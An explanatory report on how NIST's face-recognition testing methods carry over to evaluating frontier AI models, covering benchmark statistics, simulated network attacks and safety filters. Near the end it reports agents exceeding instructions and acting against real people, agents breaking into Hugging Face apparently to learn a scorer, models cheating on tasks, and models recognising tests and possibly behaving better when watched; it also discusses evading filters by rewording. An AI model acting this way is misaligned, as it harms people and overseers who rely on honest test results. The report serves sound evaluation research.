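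The tasks came from nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They covered hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, and CAISI committed to the list before it had the results. Two of the nine, PortBench and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, were not public. CAISI built PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language. The ARC-AGI-2 tasks are visual puzzles.

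For tasks with many steps, CAISI ran every model in the same harness, a program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results for use in the next step. It also capped the text each model could process, measured in tokens, which are fragments about the length of a short word. The cap is in weighted tokens: output counts in full, new input counts at 23%, and all input, including text processed again at every step, counts at 2%. A model that writes 10,000 tokens, takes in 100,000 new ones and processes two million input tokens in all would use 10,000 + 23,000 + 40,000, or 73,000 weighted tokens. The cap was one million per task for PortBench and the hacking challenges, and half a million for SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair. CAISI did not state how many times each model attempted each task.

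| Benchmark | Open to the public? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (software) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (puzzles) | No | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 100% | 92% | 97% |
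| Overall rating, with 95% interval | | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro came close to the American models on several public benchmarks and fell well behind on both hidden ones. We would expect this if its training data had included public questions. But the model also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, although CAISI had to estimate that score from a sample of the tasks. The type of task may therefore matter as much as whether the questions are public. Every model scored close to 100% on the mathematics questions, so those scores could not differ much.

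#### One rating from nine benchmarks

CAISI calculated the overall rating with item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who answer questions of varying difficulty. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When a model's capability equals a task's difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. The software finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the whole table of models and tasks, and CAISI converts them to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points, which multiplies the odds by about 14. GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, and 61% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves 10% of the time.

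The formula assumes that a more capable model has better odds on every task, but in the table DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 at mathematics and lost to it at hacking. A single rating is a fair summary of average performance, but an agency worried about hacking should look at the hacking results.

CAISI's main finding was that DeepSeek's model lagged the American frontier by about eight months, but it gave no interval for that figure. If the frontier rose by about 460 points in those eight months, the published margin of 28 points corresponds to only about two weeks. The choice of tasks affects the estimate far more. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, its model was level with American models about two months old. AISI tested only hacking and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. All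 three estimates may be right for their own tasks, but a confidence interval around any one of them would not cover the others.

### NIST's guidance on measuring language models

NIST has issued two documents on how to do this kind of work better. NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, is voluntary guidance on choosing and running benchmarks and reporting the results. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments on the first public draft by 31 March 2026, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version. Princeton researchers submitted their findings on the reliability of AI agents in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). Other governments already refer to the draft. A July 2026 best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, does not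 cover tests of agents and refers readers to AI 800-2, among other sources, for matters such as harness design.

NIST AI 800-3, a statistical report published in February 2026, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a benchmark, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all questions of that kind, of which the benchmark is a sample.

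Suppose a benchmark has ten questions and a tester asks a model each one ten times. The model answers the questions correctly 10, 10, 10, 10, 9, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1 times. With 70 of 100 answers correct, the best simple estimate of both quantities is 70%, but their uncertainties are very different.

| What the tester wants to know | What could have come out differently | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
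| Accuracy on these ten questions | The model's answers on another try | About 64% to 76% |
| Accuracy on questions of this kind | The answers and the choice of questions | About 45% to 95% |

Asking each question a hundred times would narrow the first interval to about two points either side of 70%. The second interval would barely change, because its width depends mostly on having only ten questions. A tester can narrow it only by writing more questions, just as a face recognition test needs more people rather than more pairs.

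NIST recommends the generalized linear mixed model. Its simplest form resembles the formula that CAISI uses for its ratings, but it treats the questions' difficulties as draws from a bell curve whose width the software estimates. Generalized accuracy is the AI model's average chance of answering correctly over that curve. For example, if an AI model has a capability of 1 and three questions have difficulties of −2, 0 and 2, its chances of answering them correctly are 95%, 73% and 27%, which average 65%. That is lower than its 73% chance on a question of middling difficulty, so a tester who used only the middle of the curve would overstate the AI model's accuracy.

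NIST tried the method on 22 models and three benchmarks. It often gave more precise estimates of uncertainty than simpler calculations, and it showed which questions were hard and how much of the variation in the answers came from the questions. The gain in precision depends on the method's assumptions, including that question difficulty follows a bell curve. That assumption fits badly if the questions fall into two groups, one trivial and one nearly impossible.

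### The UK's 32-step network attack

A statistical model of question difficulty is little use for AISI's best-known test, The Last Ones, because the test is close to a single question. It simulates an attack on a company's network. AISI wanted to know whether a model could carry out a whole attack by itself, because ordinary hacking challenges test one skill at a time.

The simulated network has about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database. It must explore the network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and take programs apart to see how they work. AISI divided the attack into 32 steps and estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed, so a model that completes 16 steps has done less than half the work.

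*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the original set-up, in which the model worked in a simple harness with Kali Linux, a standard collection of hacking tools, and scorers tracked its progress through nine milestones. Each attempt in the main experiments could use up to 100 million tokens. Long attempts produce more text than a model can handle at once, so the harness condensed the earlier part of the record during the attempt.

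In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete every step, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* showed uncertainty as the range between each model's worst and best attempts. That range tends to widen with more attempts, so it is a poor way to compare a model given five attempts with one given ten. It is also not a confidence interval for the completion rate.

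The next table supplies one, calculated from the number of completed attempts on the assumption that attempts are independent.

| Model | Published in 2026 | Attempts completed | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
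| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 | Under 1% to 45% |

AISI concluded in May that the newer version of Mythos Preview was stronger. The rise from three completions to six is weak evidence for this, because a gap at least that large would appear more than a third of the time if the two versions were equally good. The better evidence came from AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version never completed and the newer one completed in three of ten attempts.

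The intervals also describe only one network. Ten attempts at The Last Ones don't show how the model would do on a different company's machines. AISI acknowledged that this network was easier to attack than a real one. It had no defenders or defensive software, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had planted a route to the database. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access.

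### A harder network, solved at the first attempt

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a better-protected network with no planted route, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it. On 1 December 2026 it announced that two OpenAI models had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. This shows that the model can get through, although by the rule of three its true failure rate could still be as high as about a quarter. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt that it finished, but that figure is less informative because the unfinished attempts may have included failures. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

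The five hours in Engadget's headline was the fastest attempt. The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The test was also slightly easier than AISI had intended. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones, and AISI had switched off a Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation. There was still no human security team to notice the attack. However, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better harness, a larger budget or human help could improve the results.

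AISI cannot join the results of two such tests into one series unless it runs the same models on both. Otherwise, there is no way to tell what result on Zero Energy is equivalent to succeeding in three of ten attempts at The Last Ones.

### What outsiders can repeat and compare

A university with enough computing power could repeat much of the DeepSeek comparison, because the model is free to download, most of the benchmarks are public, and the harness comes from Inspect, AISI's free testing package. It could not run PortBench or the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. It also could not fully repeat the tests of American models in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), because CAISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their outer safeguards switched off, and the public versions have them on. The closest substitute for a second laboratory is cooperation between CAISI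 and AISI, which tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 together in July 2026, but a joint test is not an independent repetition.

Test tasks are harder to keep secret than the labels "public" and "private" suggest. CAISI runs Chinese open-weight models on servers it controls, so the hidden tasks stay with CAISI, but it reaches OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, where every hidden task passes through computers that somebody else runs. CAISI's reports do not describe the terms that determine what happens to those tasks. Another part of NIST, the Technology Test and Evaluation Division, announced a testing programme called AITE in July 2026 that will use only data developers have not seen. It will begin with models that handle both pictures and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

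Small choices in how a test is set up can affect scores as much as the differences between models do. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI used a prompt from the developer, Z.ai, for the mathematics questions, and found that scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. The best and worst of the five models in that report were less than four points apart on each mathematics benchmark.

The token limit is another such choice. For its shorter hacking tasks, AISI estimates how long each would take a human expert and reports the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. It allows every model 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) acknowledges that this limit understates what recent models can do, but says that without it they succeed too often for the measure to work. Even with the limit, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six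 tasks that take experts eight hours or more, every time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of task models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. By May, it could no longer tell whether the pace had changed, because it had no tasks long enough to measure the newest models.

AISI's statistics are more careful for this measure than for the simulated networks. AISI recalculated each model's result 1,000 times, randomly resampling both tasks and attempts each time. This accounts for the choice of tasks, as NIST AI 800-3 recommends.

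CAISI's ratings are designed to compare models that were not all given the same tests, but a rating is less certain when it is based on fewer results. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot AI had released its weights, and the hosting arrangements restricted them to a few tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) therefore based the model's hacking rating on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and gave it a wider uncertainty interval than the other ratings.

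Test conditions can also change for reasons unrelated to measurement. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had gone beyond their instructions and taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given them internet access because a real attacker would have it. It paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran, then resumed most of its work around 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A lower score after October would not necessarily mean a weaker model, because agents can no longer look things up freely.

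The largest gap in the public record is the testing of American models before release, which CAISI's agreements cover. In the comparisons it published from September 2025 to July 2026, CAISI measured Chinese models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai against American ones. AISI has published more about American models, including Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, though mainly about hacking. Both institutes need developers' consent to test models before release, and a developer that disliked the published results could withhold its next model.

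## Which parts of the face recognition tests carry over to frontier AI models

People recommended NIST's face tests as a pattern for testing other kinds of AI years before Britain or the United States had an institute to do it. The White House's 2019 plan for AI research cited NIST's biometric testing as an example to follow, according to Biometric Update's *U.S. may expand biometric and AI benchmarking as national strategy updated*. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) used NIST's 2019 demographic study to argue that governments should measure AI systems continuously, so that companies would have a reason to narrow the gaps between demographic groups before bad publicity or new rules forced them to.

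Anthropic, which makes Claude, made the most direct proposal. In *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023), it asked Congress for an extra $15 million and about 22 more staff positions for NIST's AI work. It suggested that NIST build a voluntary testbed "similar to FRVT" for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Developers would use it to find risks before release and to compare their models with the best available. Anthropic called FRVT a "proof point" that testbeds can improve both safety and innovation.

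The face tests support the claim about innovation better than the claim about safety. Errors fell greatly while developers competed on published scores, but in September 2026 nearly all the algorithms still made most of their false matches among the same groups as in 2019. The advocates are also less independent of each other than they look. Jack Clark, who wrote the 2021 paper with Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge University, co-founded Anthropic, whose memo cites the paper. A company might prefer a voluntary test to regulation, although Anthropic's *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023) presented the testbed as a complement to other rules.

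Sceptics reply that NIST had two advantages in testing face recognition that it would not have in testing language models. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, so a developer can hardly dispute its score. There is no equally firm way to measure how persuasive a model is or to determine whether its knowledge is dangerous. The government also had millions of labelled photographs, but it has no comparable collection of text. Some sceptics would rather the government funded private and academic benchmarks, for instance through prizes.

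The Center for Data Innovation (2023), a think tank, made a similar point about fairness, which it called "subjective". It imagined two shopping sites, one that recommends products by a customer's tastes and another that also considers price. A tester could measure what each site recommends but could not tell from those measurements which site is fairer.

Both sides can cite NIST's earlier work on handwriting, which produced valuable data but a test that outsiders improved. Anthropic credited NIST with the data behind MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that helped drive progress in computer vision. But Yann LeCun and his colleagues had to remix NIST's data to make MNIST, because NIST had taken the training digits from Census Bureau employees and the test digits from high school students.

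### A defined quantity, if the score counts something that matters

The share of benchmark tasks a model solved is as clearly defined as a false match rate, but it is harder to tell what that share measures.

In comments to NIST, Wichita State University and its co-signatories distinguished the kind of testing associated with NIST, which aims to certify engineered systems through measurement, from benchmarks, which researchers build to assess progress. The face tests could serve both purposes because a false match in the test is the same kind of event as a false match at a passport gate. An AI model's wrong answer to a mathematics question harms nobody and matters to a government only as a sign of what else the model can or cannot do.

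The UK institute's simulated network attacks are closer to the face tests in this respect, because the model does something that a government wants to prevent. CAISI's overall ratings are less similar, because they combine results on hacking with results on science, mathematics and puzzles. The face testers' way of defining a quantity carries over to tests that count events of practical concern, and it is most useful for testing the safeguards around a model.

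### Testing a filter for dangerous requests

Companies use filters to stop people from getting dangerous help from a model, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. Suppose a filter gives every request a risk score from 0 to 1 and blocks those at or above a threshold. It may block a harmless request, perhaps from a chemistry student, or let a dangerous one through. These errors correspond to the false positive and the false negative in face recognition.

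To measure both, a tester needs a hidden set of requests that experts have sorted into harmless and dangerous. The following results are invented and assume equal numbers of requests in three languages.

| Language | Harmless requests blocked at 0.80 | Dangerous requests missed at 0.80 | Harmless requests blocked at 0.90 | Dangerous requests missed at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.2% | 4% | 0.02% | 9% |
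| Hindi | 0.4% | 9% | 0.05% | 17% |
| Swahili | 2.4% | 3% | 0.53% | 7% |
| All three | 1.0% | 5.3% | 0.20% | 11% |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lets most of the harmless requests through but doubles the overall miss rate. A tester who followed NIST's practice would fix the share of harmless requests blocked, say at 1%, and report that this filter misses 5.3% of dangerous requests. A government could then compare this filter with another company's at the same 1%, even if the two score requests on different scales.

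At a single threshold of 0.80, the filter blocks harmless requests in Swahili 12 times as often as in English, and misses dangerous requests in Hindi more than twice as often as in English. These differences do not appear in the overall figures. If the tester set a separate threshold for each language, it could report equal shares of wrongly blocked requests, as academic studies once did for faces, but users would never see those results.

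Attackers can choose their language, so the 9% miss rate for Hindi matters more than the average. NIST paired similar people for the same reason, since impostors can choose whom to impersonate. Attackers can also reword a refused request and try again. If each of ten rewordings had an independent 9% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed 61% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from each refusal, so testers would have to measure persistent attacks separately.

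The choice of threshold also depends on how many requests are harmless. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, a million requests include 100 dangerous ones. At a threshold of 0.80, the filter would stop about 95 of these and about 10,000 harmless requests. Most companies would probably want a threshold that stops far fewer harmless requests, and the tester would need many more harmless requests to measure these rarer errors.

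The face testers' method applies to filters almost unchanged, apart from two practical problems. First, experts will disagree about how to classify some requests, such as a general question about how a toxin works, whereas they would not disagree about whose passport a photo came from. Leaving out the disputed requests would make the test easier than real use. Second, the tester needs the filter's scores. If the company reveals only whether it blocked a request, the tester gets a single point on the error trade-off curve and has to ask the company to move the threshold to get another.

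### Why a capability score has no trade-off curve

A capability test has tasks that the model is supposed to solve but none that it is supposed to fail, so it measures one type of error and has no second type to compare it with. The result is a single percentage, such as the 78% that GPT-5.5 scored on PortBench in CAISI's comparison.

Testers can plot a model's success against its token budget, but the curve doesn't trade one kind of error against another. A bigger budget costs more money without causing a different kind of mistake. A trade-off between errors can arise if the model is allowed to decline questions, because a model that declines more often will give fewer wrong answers but leave more questions unanswered.

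Capability tests become too easy sooner than face recognition tests because they lack a second type of error. NIST can make a face test harder with the same photographs by reporting misses at a stricter false match rate. But when the best model solves 42 of a benchmark's 43 problems, the tester has to write new ones.

Testers can raise the standard by requiring reliability, but this quickly becomes expensive. Showing that a model fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 successes in a row, by the rule of three. The median attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra on the UK institute's Zero Energy network cost $168, so 300 attempts would cost about $50,000.

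A government that acts on a capability score can make two kinds of error. Suppose it restricts any model that scores above 70% on a hacking test. It may restrict a model that would have done no harm, or allow one that helps criminals. To estimate how often each error happens, the government would need many models whose effects it knew. There are only a few dozen frontier models, and nobody knows what most of them would have done under a different policy. The choice of 70% would therefore be a judgement, however precisely the tester measured the scores.

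### Right answers exist, but the answer keys need checking

The sceptics are right about some tests but not others. In a simulated network, testers can see whether a model reached the protected database. In mathematics, the correct answer can be even more certain than in face recognition. Jake Taylor, who helped to set up NIST's AI safety work in 2023, pointed out in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that anyone can check a machine-readable proof in minutes, but that engineering, biotechnology and defence lag behind mathematics in this respect. Whether a model's answer about a virus would help someone make a weapon depends on what that person already knows and has in the laboratory.

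A benchmark's grading can reject correct answers. SWE-bench Verified, which CAISI used, asks models to repair real software faults and checks each repair by running test programs. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct repairs. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, which is larger than the seven-percentage-point spread between the three models in CAISI's comparison.

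Such flaws don't affect every model equally. The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembers the published repair can reproduce it and pass, while a model that works out a different correct repair may fail, so a higher score could reflect memory instead of skill.

In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42% of them. NIST's files also contain errors, in the form of wrong names, but it had fingerprints to confirm the identities in its mugshots. AI testers need some equivalent, such as experts who solve each problem without seeing the official answer. Testing against known answers carries over to hacking, programming and mathematics, but checking the answers may take as much work as writing the questions.

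### Hidden data carries over, with weaker protection

The sceptics' argument about government data applies to the tests from 2002 onwards, which used visa and police archives, but not to FERET, whose hidden photographs showed volunteers. The method therefore did not need an archive that only the government had.

Governments may again have an advantage in testing for the risks that worry them most, because officials know things about weapons and cyberattacks that they cannot share with companies. CAISI's interagency task force lets officials from across the government test models in classified settings, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Taylor also mentioned a classified hacking benchmark that the US government uses to define which frontier models a recent executive order covers.

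In other fields, NIST is asking outsiders for data. Under its new AITE programme, a researcher can contribute an original dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. In return, the researcher learns how well leading models do the task. NIST (2026) hopes to reach hundreds of tasks, datasets and fields, but it started with one model's results and three tests, which cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in video. NIST's *FAQs* warn that scores on so few tasks may not hold for new ones.

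Leaks also distort small tests more. One leaked photograph among several million hardly changes the error rates, but one leaked problem out of 43 accounts for more than two percentage points of the score. NIST keeps its photographs secret by running the face recognition software on its own computers. When an AI model runs on somebody else's servers, only a contract can keep the questions secret.

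A tester can avoid some of this by using material too new for any model to have trained on. *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (2025) did this for faces by using only recently published images. A government testing AI models could similarly use new questions in every round and publish them afterwards so that outsiders could check them. It would have to pay for a new set each time and show that it was as hard as the last.

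### What counts as the submission

NIST scores the finished file that a face recognition developer submits. An AI model's score also depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported two results on the same day for the same model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model retains during a long task.

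Both figures are correct. The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like result because it comes from a harness that favours no provider. The higher figure shows what the model can do with software designed to suit it, which is more relevant to someone worried about the most it can do. Either number is hard to interpret unless the harness is named, just as a false non-match rate is hard to interpret without its threshold.

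The sponsors of the 2000 face recognition test ran separate tests of algorithms and complete products. AI testers could similarly publish one score for a model in a common harness and another in the developer's best harness. Each score would need a record of the model version, the token budget and which safeguards were on.

Keeping the model itself fixed is harder. *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* noted that NIST does not test face recognition sold as a cloud service and that some vendors never submit their software. The paper compared five cloud services. Excluding cloud services leaves a gap in NIST's coverage of face recognition, but the same exclusion would rule out most frontier models, because they reach their customers that way.

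A developer can change a cloud model, its filters or its hidden instructions without changing its name. NIST's opening check, which compares outputs on two computers, would not detect this, because a language model often gives different answers to the same question. A tester could repeat a sample of tasks many times and look for a shift in the success rate. That would reveal a large change but probably not a small one. An open-weight model, which the tester can download and keep, is as fixed as a face recognition submission, apart from the harness.

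### Public results depend on consent and politics

Developers cannot hide a bad result in the face recognition tests, but CAISI's tests of unreleased American models have produced much less public evidence. The government's TRAINS task force has not disclosed which benchmarks it will use, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*.

Taylor wants CAISI to publish some of its evaluations alongside the classified ones, and he wants federal agencies to demand such evidence when they buy AI systems. His precedent is FIPS 140, a programme under which NIST has validated encryption products since 1995. He answers the objection that publication would show adversaries what to evade by arguing that the algorithms protecting federal systems are public too.

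Testers can publish their methods for evaluating AI models, just as cryptographers can publish a good cipher and rely on a secret key to keep it secure. But a benchmark question loses its value once a developer can train on it. The face tests are a better example for AI testing than encryption, because NIST publishes its methods and results but keeps the photographs hidden. They also differ from FIPS 140 testing, which gives purchasing officers a verdict they can use, in that they produce error rates that somebody still has to interpret. Virginia's experience suggests that adding a pass mark later is harder than expected.

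Even the face recognition results may not stay public. At Arvind Raman's 2026 confirmation hearing for NIST director, Senator Ed Markey asked him to commit to full public access. Raman said he did not know the programme's status and promised only to maintain NIST's leadership in measuring AI, according to Biometric Update's *NIST nominee pressed on AI standards, facial recognition oversight*. No technical obstacle prevents a government from regularly publishing results for AI models, but if it relies on developers to grant access voluntarily, it has to persuade them to accept the publication of bad results.

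### AI models can react to the test

Unlike a face recognition algorithm, an AI agent can search for the answers to its test. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

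Less dramatic cheating can also make a score hard to interpret. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For GPT-5.6 Sol, its June 2026 estimates were 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. The estimate is lower if those attempts count as failures and higher if they count as successes. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the two larger figures are very rough. Even so, a scoring rule that can change the result more than twentyfold is part of the definition of a time horizon, and testers should settle it before they see the results.

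Models can also recognise tests without cheating. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one of each at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human readers in the study reached 92%. Newer models may well do better.

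Recognising a test does little to help a model solve a mathematics problem, but it can seriously distort a test of whether the model will deceive its user or misuse its access, because the model may behave better in the test than in actual use. Similarly, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model could pick up such behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

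The face testers' precautions, such as random file names, are the feature that carries over least to AI models, because they hide the answers but not the fact that a test is under way. An AI tester can run an obviously artificial version of a task and a realistic one, then compare the model's behaviour. A difference would be a warning that the model may behave differently when it recognises a test, but finding no difference would prove little, because the model might have recognised both as tests.

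### Twenty-six years against one

NIST published its full demographic study on 19 December 2019, 26 years after FERET began in 1993. AI testers do not have that long, because models' scores can rise sharply within months. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50% on it. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, although the later figure is for the corrected problems. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

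Face recognition has had the same problem, over a longer period. Kim and colleagues chart scores levelling off on one academic face benchmark after another as little room for improvement remained. NIST's tests stayed useful for longer, partly because NIST kept the photographs hidden and partly because it could keep measuring rarer errors.

The methods also took less than 26 years to develop. The testers had drawn an error trade-off curve by 1994 and compared results for men and women in 2002. Much of the later delay came from a lack of demand, suitable data and regular testing. AI testers can use the finished methods immediately, and could report a filter's errors by language in the first month. Writing and checking hard tasks takes longer. For example, the UK institute spent five months on a network that models solved at the first attempt.

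NIST's schedule would also need to change. The face tests have a four-month wait between entries. At the pace the UK institute estimated in February 2026, the length of hacking task that models can complete would grow by about 80% in that time.

Taylor proposes measuring models during development, as chip makers measure a wafer at each stage of production instead of only at the end. He would put government-funded evaluators inside the companies. They would find problems sooner than NIST's face testers, who see only finished software, but they would depend on the goodwill of the people whose work they were judging. Taylor objects to an industry-funded testing body because it would place measurement inside the institutions being measured. Even with government funding, his evaluators would face some of the same pressure.

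Tests of filters should stay useful longer than tests of capability. As filters improve, a tester can keep the same harmless requests and lower the share that a filter may wrongly block, from 1% to 0.1% and then to 0.01%, if there are enough requests to measure such low rates. The tester will need to replace the dangerous requests more often, because attackers will find new ways to ask.
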